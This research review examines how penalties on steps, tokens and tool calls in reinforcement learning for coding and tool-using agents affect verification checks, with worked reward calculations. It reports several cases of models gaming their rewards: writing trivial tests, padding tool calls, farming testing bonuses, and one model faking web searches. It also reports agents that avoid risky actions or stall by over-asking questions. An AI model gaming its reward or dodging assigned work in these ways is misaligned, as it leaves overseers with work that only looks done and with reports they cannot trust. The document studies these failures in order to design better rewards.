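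The early figures are also less reliable than the later ones. The percentages in the analysis imply only about 1,200 edits up to February 12, compared with about 15,000 between March 8 and March 23. The analysis also lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model. Since a prompt normally needs at least one request, some of the early records are probably missing.

In this case, the agent's reading and effort fell together, but this doesn't show the effect of a training penalty. Lower effort may have caused the agent to read less, but a new model or a different kind of work could have reduced both.

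### The comparison that would isolate the charge

To measure a penalty's effect, a developer would train the same starting model twice, with the same tasks, outcome reward, and token and time limits, and apply the penalty in only one run. The developer would then give both agents the same new tasks, prompt and effort setting, and count how often each agent reads before editing, tests after editing and confirms before taking risky actions.

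A run without the penalty is needed for comparison because checking can rise or fall during training even when nothing penalizes it. Suppose an agent runs four tests per task before training and two after training with a penalty. If the agent trained without the penalty also drops to two, the penalty probably made little difference. If that agent rises to five, the penalty removed three tests per task, while comparing before and after would suggest it removed two. The developer would also need to repeat each run, since two runs with identical settings can produce agents that behave differently.

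*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) uses a similar design to study a bonus for tool use. It trains models that can crop and enlarge images, and compares three versions with the same training budget and evaluation. One has no tool during training, one earns reward only for correct answers, and one earns an extra 0.1 for correct answers that use the tool. The bonus changed how the models used the tool but did not change the main result that training did more to reduce the harm from bad tool calls than to correct mistakes the models made without the tool. Replacing the bonus with a penalty would give the comparison needed for coding agents.

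Deng and colleagues have already run a similar experiment. They continued training Arbiter from one checkpoint in two runs, one with the length penalty switched on for three blocks of 20 training steps and the other without it. They compared mean reward, response length and the share of aborted rollouts. Counting the tests in those rollouts would give a first direct estimate of how the penalty affected checking.

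## Does it help to charge only successful or easy episodes?

Many developers penalize only certain episodes (rollouts), either those that solved the task or those on tasks the agent usually solves. These limits prevent some serious training failures. They do much less to protect ordinary checks, because most of those happen in successful episodes on easy tasks, where the penalty still applies.

### Charging only successful rollouts

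With success gating, a rollout that fails its task receives no penalty. Without gating, an agent that can't solve a task scores higher if it gives up early. At a penalty of 0.01 per step, a failure after 2 steps scores −0.02 and a failure after 30 steps scores −0.30. With gating, both score 0, so the agent can keep looking for a solution without lowering its score.

Gating doesn't make a check any cheaper. Suppose a fix takes $T$ steps without the check, an unchecked fix fails with probability $p$, and a perfect check takes $n$ steps. With an outcome reward of 1, the check now pays only if

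$$\lambda < \frac{p}{n + pT}$$

For a five-step fix, a three-step check and a 2% failure rate, the break-even charge is 0.0065 per step with gating, slightly below the 0.0067 without it. For a hundred-step task it falls to 0.004. Gating lowers the break-even charge because a failed rollout is no longer charged for its other steps, so failing reduces the reward by a little less.

Penalizing length only in successful episodes doesn't reliably protect accuracy either. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's length penalty, which applies only to correct answers. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 training steps. By the end of the run, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 81.9% before training to 68.5%, and answers were a tenth of their original length.

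Accuracy fell most on hard problems. It dropped from 74.1% to 32.1% on the 2024 AIME, but only from 95.4% to 94.6% on the school problems in GSM8K, even though the average GSM8K answer shrank from 2,370 tokens to 250. The easy answers evidently contained a lot of text the model didn't need, which is a good argument for basing the penalty on difficulty.

### Charging only on easier tasks

Dai and colleagues propose GRPO-λ. The model answers each of 128 questions 16 times, and the training system ranks the questions by the share of correct answers. The length penalty applies to correct answers to the top 20% of questions. For the rest, the reward is 1 or 0 regardless of length. Because the rule uses a ranking, the penalty always applies to some questions, even in a batch where the model does badly throughout.

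Training with GRPO-λ stayed stable for 100 steps. Average accuracy reached 83.4%, and answers were 47% shorter than before training. An earlier checkpoint from the run that collapsed had an accuracy of 81.9% with answers 45% shorter, so stopping that run in time would have given most of the same reduction in length. The main benefit of GRPO-λ was that training could continue without collapsing.

Peng and colleagues use a sliding scale instead of a cut-off. Their method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes separate advantages for accuracy and length, then subtracts $\beta$ times the length advantage from the accuracy advantage. If $n$ of $N$ answers are correct, the length advantage of a correct answer is

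$$A_i^{\text{len}} = \frac{n}{N}\left(\sigma(z_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\sigma(z_j)\right)$$

The terms $z$ and $\sigma$ are defined as in Arora and Zanette's formula, so $\sigma(z)$ is larger for longer answers. The sum covers only correct answers. The factor $n/N$ weakens the penalty on hard questions and leaves it at full strength when every answer is correct.

In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing that factor lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 26.5% to 21.9%, but hardly changed accuracy on an easier set of math problems. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop is between one and two problems, though it fits the pattern Dai and colleagues found.

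The other half of DDCA, comparing correct answers only with one another, does not make the model more cautious. When Peng and colleagues let wrong answers back into the comparison, answers to the easier problems grew from 3,248 tokens to 3,973 and accuracy barely changed. Excluding wrong answers therefore made the length penalty more effective. They also warn that too large a $\beta$ might lead the model to "skip necessary verification steps" on extremely hard problems.

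Fang and Sun count a task as easy enough to charge if more than 20% of its rollouts succeed. With their groups of 16, that means at least four successes, so a task the model fails three times out of four can still carry the charge. *AdaTIR* then limits how far the charge can change the advantage of a correct rollout:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{acc}} + \beta\,\text{clip}\bigl(A_i^{\text{eff}},\, -b_i,\, b_i\bigr), \qquad b_i = \eta + \delta\,|A_i^{\text{acc}}|$$

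Here $A_i^{\text{acc}}$ is the advantage from accuracy, and $A_i^{\text{eff}}$ is the advantage from making fewer tool calls, clipped to between $-b_i$ and $b_i$. With the paper's settings ($\beta = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.0001$), a correct rollout in a mixed group keeps at least about 11% of its accuracy advantage, however many calls it makes. When every rollout succeeds, the accuracy advantage is zero, and the charge can't change any advantage by more than 0.00009.

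#### Rollouts that must work without tools

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, add direct evidence about whether a question needs a tool. In every group of 16 rollouts, at least two have to answer without tools. The prompt forbids tool calls, and the training system blocks any the model attempts. The reward is then

$$\tilde{R}_i = \bigl[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}\bigr]R_i$$

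where $R_i$ is the original reward, $d$ is the share of rollouts that failed, $c_i$ is the number of tool calls, and $c_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in any correct rollout. With $\beta = 1$, which they used in their main experiments, one extra call cuts a successful rollout's reward from 1 to 0.37 when the whole group succeeds. It cuts it to 0.68 when half the group succeeds, and only to 0.92 when just two of the 16 rollouts do.

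If a model answers an arithmetic question correctly without a calculator, that is fair evidence that it didn't need one. Success is poor evidence that a coding agent didn't need to open a file, because the agent might guess the file's contents correctly once and wrongly the next time.

Across nine sets of mathematics and factual questions, the method raised average scores by 7% to 10% compared with plain GRPO and cut tool calls by 18% to 25%, depending on the model. It also changed how training weights individual tokens, so comparing it with a version that lacks only the penalty better shows the penalty's effect. On HotpotQA, removing the penalty raised searches from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and lowered the score for overlap with the correct answer from 54.1 to 51.2. On a mathematics benchmark, removing it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 87.6%, although tool calls hardly changed, so some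 of the accuracy gain must come from something other than making fewer calls.

### Waiting until the agent is competent

Chen and colleagues also argue that strong tool penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. This is plausible, because early tool calls often fail and so add a penalty with little benefit. But they offer the argument as a criticism of *OTC* and don't compare early penalties with late ones. Their own formula delays the penalty automatically, since $d$ is high while the model is still weak. Runs with different values of $\beta$ performed similarly for roughly the first 25 training steps.

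Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, build the delay into the rule. Their "lazy" length penalty applies only when three conditions hold:

- The answer is correct.
- Training accuracy is improving steadily.
- The answer is longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance.

On logic puzzles, responses during training were 40% shorter on average, and performance rose by 14 points. On mathematics, responses were 33% shorter with no loss of performance.

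The tolerance is the part of this rule that helps checking most. If the tolerance is 500 tokens and an answer is otherwise about as long as the shortest correct one, a 300-token check incurs no penalty, but a 600-token check does, even if it is no more wasteful.

Other methods also use accuracy to decide when or how much to charge. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes an earlier version of the lazy penalty that switched off when a batch's accuracy dropped, and ASRR, which charges only once accuracy reaches a target. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the size of the penalty continuously. This shortened responses by more than half at comparable accuracy and avoided the collapse that occurred with a fixed penalty.

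An accuracy monitor can catch a collapse like the one Dai and colleagues saw. The loss of a check that prevents one failure in fifty would be hard for it to detect, because the mix of easy and hard tasks can move a batch's accuracy by more than that. If the training tests don't cover the fault, losing the check has no effect on accuracy.

### Arbiter's rule

Deng and colleagues combine several of these ideas in the length penalty they used for Arbiter, the agent that judges contest programs. Within a group $G$ of 16 rollouts, let $S$ be the rollouts tied for the highest raw reward, and let $B$ be the upper quartile of their lengths, which about a quarter of them exceed. The adjusted reward is

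$$\tilde{R}_i = \begin{cases} R_i - 0.6 & \text{if } R_i \ge 0.9,\ L_i > B \text{ and } \dfrac{|S|}{|G|} \ge \dfrac{1}{4} \\[1.5ex] R_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition exempts failures from the penalty, and the last exempts successes on hard programs, where fewer than four rollouts share the top reward. Even when penalized for length, a success scores above 0.3, while a rejection without a working counterexample scores at most 0.2.

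Suppose all 16 rollouts examine a correct program and accept it. Each earns a raw reward of 1, and then the four longest drop to 0.4. The group's mean is 0.85, so those four have an advantage of −0.45 and the other twelve have +0.15. The program had no faults to find, and the four longest may be the ones that tested it most thoroughly.

#### A threshold that moves

The training system recalculates $B$ at every step. If $B$ is 24,000 tokens, a successful rollout of 22,000 tokens gets no penalty. If all the successful rollouts later become a quarter shorter, $B$ falls to 18,000 and a successful 22,000-token rollout loses 0.6. Some rollouts will nearly always be in the longest quarter, so the penalty keeps pushing rollouts to get shorter even after the waste is gone. This helps explain why Arbiter's responses kept shrinking past their best length when the penalty was always on.

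That threshold can rise again if successful rollouts get longer, but the one in *HAPO* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) can only fall. It is the length of the shortest correct answer to each problem so far in training, and the model earns a reward for beating it. A correct answer of the same length neither gains nor loses, while one that is 20% longer loses 0.31. If the shortest answer contained no check, a later answer that adds one is at a disadvantage for the rest of training. In tests on three small models, answers became 33% to 59% shorter and accuracy fell by 2% to 5%.

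#### Switching the penalty off

Deng and colleagues turned Arbiter's penalty on by hand when the reward stopped rising. They kept it on for 20 training steps each time, starting at steps 90, 160 and 230. Between these periods, the original reward applied, so longer attempts could become common again if they succeeded more often.

If the penalty has made a check rare, that last condition means the breaks can make it more common again only through groups in which rollouts without the check fail.

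Still, the penalty seems to have helped Arbiter overall. The run with the penalty stayed more accurate and had fewer aborted rollouts than the comparison run that continued without it. In the comparison run, accuracy in accepting or rejecting programs fell from 74.8% at step 79 to 57.8% at step 179, while the share of faulty programs left unjudged because the rollout was aborted rose from 4.5% to 17.7%.

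The trained Arbiter also wrote 22% to 33% fewer tokens per program than the same model before training, but took slightly more turns. This is the best evidence so far that penalizing only some episodes can cut waste and leave checking largely intact, although other parts of the training may have kept the number of turns up.

### A call budget for each task

A budget based on the task doesn't tighten as the agent gets faster. In *Synthesize and Reward*, the budget is 1.5 times the number of tool calls in a reference solution, rounded up, which gives the six calls for a four-call task mentioned earlier. The penalty doesn't depend on success, so failed rollouts can be penalized too.

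The paper retrained a 4-billion-parameter model twice, once without the penalty and once with the penalty but without the spare calls. It tested each version on three tool-use benchmarks.

| Training reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge above the budget, with spare calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No charge | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Charge on every call beyond the reference | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

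The paper credits its efficiency term with a total of about 9 points across the three benchmarks, but that is the loss from removing only the spare calls. Removing the entire charge lost about 6 points. On two of the benchmarks, a charge without spare calls did worse than no charge, which suggests that some calls beyond the reference were useful.

The evidence isn't strong, because each row seems to come from a single training run. The BFCL score fell by 6.4 points when the researchers generated the training data with a different model, and they treated that drop as noise, though it was nearly as large as the drop from removing the spare calls.

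#### Does the reference contain any checks?

Four calls plus two spare ones is generous if the reference already includes the checks a careful agent would make. Otherwise, the agent has to fit those checks, along with any retries and exploratory calls, into the two spare ones.

The references in *Synthesize and Reward* probably contain few confirming lookups. A language model writes these references by working through requests built around chains of two to five tools, where one call supplies something the next one needs. Before writing a request, the system looks up real accounts, names and other records, and tells the model to use only those. The account number in a request therefore exists, and the model has little reason to confirm it, whereas a customer in real use may give the wrong number.

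Another part of the reward can penalize a check even when the agent stays within the budget. This part is at most 0.2 and is proportional to the share of the agent's calls that use tools found in the reference. If the agent makes the four reference calls and then confirms the result with a tool that isn't in the reference, this share falls from 100% to 80%, and the reward falls by 0.04. Exceeding the budget by one call lowers the reward by only 0.0125. A developer who uses this kind of budget should read a sample of the references and count the checks in them.

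### A check that finds nothing wrong

When a check finds nothing wrong, the rollout usually succeeds. If skipping the check causes a failure only one time in fifty, nearly every rollout succeeds and the task counts as easy. Most of these rules apply the penalty in that situation.

The table compares the rules on a simple case with 16 rollouts. Eight make one extra tool call, a check that catches every fault, and eight skip it. The rollouts are otherwise almost identical, and nothing else can make them fail. The table shows how often rollouts that skip the check would have to fail before training favoured the check, calculated from each method's formula.

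| Rule | Failure rate at which the check starts to pay |
|---|---|
| Success gating, with 0.01 per step | 1% |
| DDCA, from Peng and colleagues, with β = 0.2 | 8.5% |
| GRPO-λ, from Dai and colleagues | 16–20%, depending on how the group ranks |
| Arbiter's rule, from Deng and colleagues, while active | 26% |
| Difficulty-weighted reward, from Chen and colleagues, ignoring the tool-free rollouts | Nearly 50% |
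| *AdaTIR*, from Fang and Sun | Less than 0.1% |
| Lazy penalty, from Yuan and colleagues | Any rate above zero, if the check fits within the tolerance |
| Call budget, from *Synthesize and Reward* | Any rate above zero, if the check fits within the budget and uses a tool from the reference |

The figures for DDCA, GRPO-λ and Arbiter are higher than they would be in most real groups, because rollouts differ in length for many reasons and a short check often makes little difference to how a rollout's length compares with the others. If a test raises a rollout's chance of being in Arbiter's longest quarter from 25% to 30%, it lowers the reward by 0.03 on average.

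*AdaTIR* does well in the table only because the check can prevent every failure there. Suppose instead that four of the 16 rollouts, two with the check and two without, fail in ways the check can't prevent. Successful rollouts then have an advantage of about 0.66 if they make one call, and about 0.06 if they make a second call to check. The penalty is therefore strongest on tasks that the agent sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the check. Such tasks are common in competition mathematics, which Fang and Sun used for training, and their agent almost stopped using tools on easy problems as well.

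#### What counts as redundant

In one of Fang and Sun's examples, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour for four hours. The model trained without the penalty worked out that the answer was 8 centimetres, then ran a short program to verify it. Fang and Sun call this check redundant, which is reasonable for such a simple calculation.

Their error analysis suggests that the charged agent also gave up some useful calls. They excluded problems that both models failed because of basic limits in ability, then sorted the remaining errors by cause. On GSM8K, 91.6% of the charged agent's remaining errors came from calculating or reasoning without a tool when it needed one, compared with 32.8% for the uncharged agent. The charged agent was still more accurate overall, so the trade was worthwhile on this benchmark.

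One such error occurred on a contest problem in which players remove one or four tokens from a pile. The model guessed that the player to move loses only when the number of tokens is a multiple of 5. It wrote that it would verify the pattern, then called it correct without running anything. A few lines of code would have shown that the player to move also loses with 2 or 7 tokens.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to separate useful steps from redundant ones within a response. It penalizes only responses longer than the median correct one, and puts most of the penalty on steps that add little to a probability-based measure of progress. This could spare a long calculation that leads to the answer. But a step that confirms an answer to which the model already assigns a high probability would probably add little to that measure, so it could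 receive more of the penalty than the calculation it confirms.

#### Why an easy task can still need a check

These rules protect exploration on hard tasks, but the penalty still applies to routine checks on easy ones. Under most of the rules, an agent that solves a problem once in 16 attempts can use as many steps as it needs, and results from Dai and colleagues and from Peng and colleagues suggest that this helps preserve accuracy.

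An agent needs fewer checks on tasks it nearly always solves, which is a point in favor of these rules. But a single group of rollouts is weak evidence that skipping a check is safe. If eight rollouts skip a check and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level.

More training would narrow that range, but the success rate still wouldn't show how much harm a failure does. An agent that deletes customer accounts on request might succeed in every training rollout without confirming any account numbers, because every request contains the right one. Any measure based on success rates would rate this task as easy, so most of these rules would apply the full penalty to a lookup that confirms the number.

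## Can a reward exempt, require or pay for checks?

Rules based on success or difficulty determine which rollouts are penalized. A developer can instead vary the reward by type of action, so that the agent isn't penalized for looking up an account number before deleting the account, however easy the task. Published designs penalize only errors, penalize an action taken without its check, reward each check, or reward what a check finds.

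### Charging only for errors

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding agents trained without penalties for steps, tool calls or tokens. A rollout receives 1 if the final code passes its tests and 0 if it fails or runs out of time or steps. An agent that reads ten files before an edit gets the same reward as one that reads none, provided both fixes pass. When a tool call fails, the tokens the agent wrote in that step receive a penalty of −0.05, and the rest of the rollout is unaffected.

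This penalty is small. Suppose four of eight equally long rollouts succeed. Poolside compares each rollout with the average of the others, so a success has an advantage of about 0.57. If the penalty simply lowers that number, a failed call inside a successful rollout still has an advantage of about 0.52, and training encourages it. The penalty discourages the call only when all eight rollouts succeed, and even then the call's advantage is only −0.05, because Poolside doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

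An error isn't always a mistake, though. Programmers often start on a bug report by writing a script that crashes, to confirm that the bug exists. If every crash counts as an error, an agent that does this is penalized, while an agent that edits the code without reproducing the bug isn't. A test run that finds a fault can also be penalized, because many test programs signal failure with an error code.

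Ruan and colleagues penalize invalid actions and a chosen set of tool, command and execution errors. The penalty is 0.5, which their clipping rule reduces to 0.25 per turn. Whether it discourages checks depends on which errors are in the set. The set should include calls to tools that don't exist, but not crashes that reproduce the reported bug.

*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that can return to earlier points in its own work. It penalizes individual turns, and only in successful rollouts. A turn with a malformed or rejected call loses 1, the whole reward. In research tasks, a turn loses 0.2 if a judge model labels its search as outside the agent's current instruction. This second penalty is more likely to discourage checks, because the judge may label a search out of scope when the agent is confirming a fact it wasn't told to look up.

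The formula avoids the problem that standard GRPO has with groups in which every rollout succeeds. It computes the mean and standard deviation from task outcomes alone, and divides by 1 when all the outcomes are the same. If every rollout succeeds, an out-of-scope turn has an advantage of −0.2 and the other turns have zero, so normalization doesn't enlarge a small penalty.

Ignoring errors can also encourage them. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a period when the training data left out broken tool calls. Composer could then avoid a negative reward by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples.

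### What free reads and minimum counts invite

If a reward penalizes only errors, successful reads carry no penalty, however often the agent repeats them. Exempting reads from an ordinary step penalty has the same effect. Either way, the billing agent can check the second file without penalty, but it can also read the first file a tenth time. These extra reads still add to the developer's computing bill.

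A narrower exemption would exempt a reread only if the file has changed or its text is no longer in the prompt. Software that records the time of each read could apply most of this rule. Shell commands are harder to classify, because one command can read a file, change it, or do both.

An agent that isn't penalized for reading files might also open fifty at once. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty for another coding agent that applies only to parallel tool calls beyond a threshold, so ordinary batches don't incur it.

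Poolside requires a minimum number of tool calls and gives a reward of −0.1 to an agent that stops before reaching it. Poolside tuned the minimum to suppress attempts that "give up" before verifying the solution.

The training system applies this rule before it runs the task's own tests, and the first rule a rollout fails decides its reward. Suppose the minimum is four calls. A billing agent that reads one file, edits it correctly and stops has made two calls, so it gets −0.1 instead of 1. It can earn the full reward by also reading the second file and running the tests, or by listing a directory twice, because the rule only counts calls.

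*Proof-of-Use* (2025), which studies research agents, calls this kind of behaviour tool-call hacking. The agent makes calls that satisfy the reward, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what they return. Poolside's account of its reward doesn't include a comparison with a run without the minimum, so the extra calls could have been tests or padding.

Requiring a specific check leaves less room for padding. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* requires a check on files that have changed since the agent read them. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), the coding agent can't submit a solution until it has run the tests on its latest edits.

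If training required a test run before every submission, a step penalty would no longer favour agents that skip it. The agent could still ignore the result. It might also stop testing in other software that doesn't require it, since it would never have had to decide whether a test was worth running.

### Penalizing an action that skips its check

Li and Shi penalize the agent for acting without a check instead of charging it for making one. Their method, RLVP, keeps the ordinary outcome reward and adds a second signal from a rule engine, a program that compares each action with what has happened so far. One of their rules is "read before you mutate", where to mutate something means to change it. In the billing example, the method would work like this:

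1. The agent asks to edit the second billing file. The rule engine looks up whether the agent has read it.
2. If the agent hasn't, the engine places a penalty on the tokens of the edit request. If the agent did read the file first, the engine places a credit on the tokens of that read.
3. After all the rollouts finish, the training system normalizes the outcome rewards across the group. It normalizes the penalties and credits separately.
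4. The system combines the two signals and updates the model.

Normalizing the outcome and rule rewards separately keeps large differences in outcome from masking the smaller rule signal. This matters most when every rollout in a group succeeds, because the outcome signal is then zero, but the rule signal still favours the rollouts that read the file first. A step penalty in the same group favours the rollouts that skipped that read.

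A simplified calculation shows how this changes the break-even charge. Let $v$ be the penalty for skipping the check and $b$ the credit for making it, and add everything into a single reward. A perfect check of $n$ steps then pays if

$$\lambda n < pL + v + b$$

where $\lambda$, $p$ and $L$ are, as before, the charge per step, the failure rate without the check and the reward lost by failing. For the three-step check with a 2% failure rate and a charge of 0.01, $v$ and $b$ together need to exceed 0.01. If no scoring test covers the fault, they need to exceed 0.03. The developer can therefore protect a check that the outcome reward doesn't value at all.

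#### The four design rules

Li and Shi give four rules for designing such a penalty:

- Penalize a specific action, such as editing an unread file, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the agent's main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. In their experiments, removing the credit made learning slower and less stable.
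- Make sure that the agent sometimes performs the compliant action during training, and define that action so that a program can verify it.

They tested the need for the last rule with a protected file. To write to it, an agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped either step, the write returned a success message but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt contained the rule, so it never earned credit for reading it. Every method that relied on reward alone failed completely. With a single scripted demonstration, training reached perfect success on held-out tasks.

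The full method therefore starts with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Once the agent complies reliably, the developer can gradually remove the penalties and credits.

Li and Shi also tried replacing the rule engine with the model's own judgment. The model caught obvious violations but almost never flagged that it had overwritten a file without reading it, even when it was given the rules. On customer-service tasks it detected every violation, with some false alarms, but training on its judgments left 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for the rule engine. Success with the rule engine averaged 33% over three runs, and the spread fits one successful run and two complete failures, so even this comparison is fragile.

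#### What the penalties changed

On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. The rules included reading before changing something, verifying a precondition before acting, and not repeating a request that had just been refused. With the full recipe, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The agents took about as many actions as before, so the drop in violations didn't come from doing less.

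This is good evidence that a reward can teach an agent to read before it changes something, but it doesn't show that the agent uses what it reads.

Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where agents work with a real command line. Here they penalized destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database.

| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
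|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The fall in violations is large compared with the variation among the five runs, but the difference in success is not. However, both agents failed about nine tasks in ten. A more capable agent might find that a destructive command is sometimes the quickest way to succeed, which would make the penalty harder to learn from. The experiment measured whether the agent avoided dangerous commands, not whether it checked that a potentially dangerous command was safe before running it.

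Only one of their experiments added a step penalty to this kind of signal, and the penalty made training worse on a task that required four stages of file operations. They describe such a penalty as useful only for very long tasks.

### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid every bad action by doing nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. Suppose an agent solves 5% of its tasks, for a reward of 1 each, and breaks two rules per attempt, at a penalty of 0.05 each. Trying earns 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05 on average, while stopping at once earns 0. Stopping is therefore the better policy unless the agent has an easy way to follow the rules.

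In the theorem-proving experiments described earlier, the agent was penalized for each invalid proof step and received no outcome reward. It stopped attempting proofs, and every run ended with zero success. Adding a credit to the penalty prevented this in only one run of three.

Requiring a check before an action can lead an agent to avoid the action altogether, and this problem is most serious when the action is hard to undo. Li and Shi trained an agent on simulated airline customer service, with general rules such as confirming before a risky call. Within a few training iterations, the agent had stopped making risky calls, including changes to reservations, so it never broke the confirmation rule.

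Rules taken from the airline's procedures worked better. One required the agent to get the customer's user ID and look up the reservation before modifying it. A correct change needs that information anyway, so rewarding the lookup also encouraged the agent to finish the task. However, none of the rule sets beat training on outcomes alone on average. The rules could be used to check whether a change was allowed, but not whether it was the one the customer wanted.

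Cursor ran into a similar problem in a deployed product. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often a sensible check, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and the share of requests that led to an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

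### Paying for each check

RLVP already rewards the agent for some checks. In one experiment, Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on software bugs that were too hard for it. They gave credit for running tests and making verifiable edits, and penalized untested edits and repeated failed commands. The agent came to run tests more often, reaching 7.6 times per episode in one training run and 12.9 in another. It solved essentially none of the tasks, the same as with the outcome reward alone.

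Li and Shi acknowledge that some of this increase was bound to happen, because the agent received credit for running tests. They see the result as evidence that an agent can learn better habits before it can solve the task. The result also shows that an agent can learn to test much more without producing any working repairs.

#### A bonus that led to endless testing

In 2026, two students ran a small code-repair experiment that had a worse result. They trained a network of about 7,000 parameters to direct a 7-billion-parameter coding model, which they left unchanged. At each step, the network chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or finishing. An attempt could last up to 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 only if the network chose to finish and the program passed its visible tests.

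The experiment compared three rewards. The first gave credit only for success. The second also subtracted 0.1 for every 2,500 tokens and 0.01 for every test call. The third gave credit for success, added bonuses for careful testing, and subtracted small penalties for habits such as finishing without a test. The figures for problems solved are averages over five training runs, with less weight given to extreme results.

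| Reward | Held-out problems solved | Coding-model calls per problem | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 73.6% | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Success, minus a charge for tokens and tests | 78.2% | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Success, plus testing bonuses | 0% | 9.0 | 14.5 |

All five runs with the bonuses ended at zero. The network had learned to collect bonuses until it ran out of steps. It spent 31% of its actions running tests, compared with 8% for the network trained with the cost charge, and chose to finish 4% of the time, compared with 19%.

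The reward amounts explain why. A new valid test earned 0.05, plus 0.10 if it caught an existing bug. Seven tests that caught the bug earned 1.05, more than the reward for repairing the program, but they could catch it only while it was unrepaired. The first test run after an edit earned another 0.02. The students had already removed the bonus for repeated runs after the same edit, but that didn't prevent the collapse.

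Four of the five runs had first learned to solve most of the problems in a small evaluation set. Three of them were solving none by the 19th training update, and the fourth was solving none by halfway through training. A developer who looked only at the early results would have thought the bonuses were working.

The plain penalty did slightly better than no penalty, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. It left the share of actions that ran tests almost unchanged, at 8% to 9%. That is mildly reassuring about small penalties, but the network was still choosing almost at random. A single answer from the coding model also solved 79.3% of the problems, which left little for checking to improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how bonuses can fail than about how penalties affect testing.

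#### Language models exploit such payments too

*COBALT* (2026) trains language models to write programs over several attempts. In preliminary runs, the reward equalled the share of tests a program passed, and the models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The final reward is 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, and zero or slightly negative otherwise.

It also adds a small reward for improvement, measured against the best earlier attempt. If a program falls from passing half its tests to passing 30%, the agent loses 0.02, and returning to half earns nothing back. This avoids the problem of the bicycle-riding agent that earned reward by going in circles.

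According to OpenAI, as quoted in a forum post by Jayjader, a training bug rewarded GPT-5.1, a released model, for superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

*Proof-of-Use* tries to prevent this by giving each piece of retrieved evidence an identifier and tying rewards to the use of specific evidence. A coding agent could similarly earn credit for reading a file only if its later edit depended on what it read. That dependence would be harder to establish when the agent found no problem in the file, since it would have made the same edit without reading it.

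#### Tests that are correct but too easy

A developer can judge the quality of a check before rewarding it, but the agent may then satisfy the judge without producing a useful check. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to solve programming problems in two stages. The model first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for validity and correctness. The first model then wrote the program and earned a further reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. Neither reward measured how much of the problem the tests covered.

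Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivial. The earlier example, in which a function that always returns an empty list passes its test, comes from this work. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. This happened because the model gained twice from an easy test, which was valid and also made the next stage easier.

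The proposed remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each stage only on its own reward, so the model gains nothing at the test-writing stage from making the tests easier for the program to pass. In ten training runs, this lowered the measured reward, but the programs did better on the held-back tests.

The result supports separating the reward for writing a test from the reward for passing it. But the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. This instruction may have affected what the model learned. MONA also doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single stage, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests.

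### Paying for what a check finds

Deng and colleagues pay Arbiter mostly for evidence. When Arbiter rejects a contest program that really is faulty, its reward builds up in parts:

| What Arbiter produces | Reward added |
|---|---|
| The verdict that the program is faulty | 0.05 |
| A script that runs and prints an input | 0.05 |
| An input that obeys the problem's rules | 0.10 |
| An input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
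| The correct type of failure | 0.05 |

Arbiter earns nothing just for running more tests. It can earn the 0.75 after one test or a hundred, but not by guessing a verdict. Training with the full reward raised the share of faulty programs that Arbiter broke from 40.6% to 62.7%.

Unlike an ordinary outcome reward, this one can also give credit for finding a fault that the official tests miss. Arbiter earns an extra 0.10 if it breaks a program that had passed all of them.

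#### A search that finds nothing

An input that breaks a program proves that the program is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is correct, because an untested input might still break it. Deng and colleagues therefore can't require equivalent evidence when Arbiter accepts a program. Accepting a correct program earns a reward of 1, whether Arbiter tested it thoroughly or guessed.

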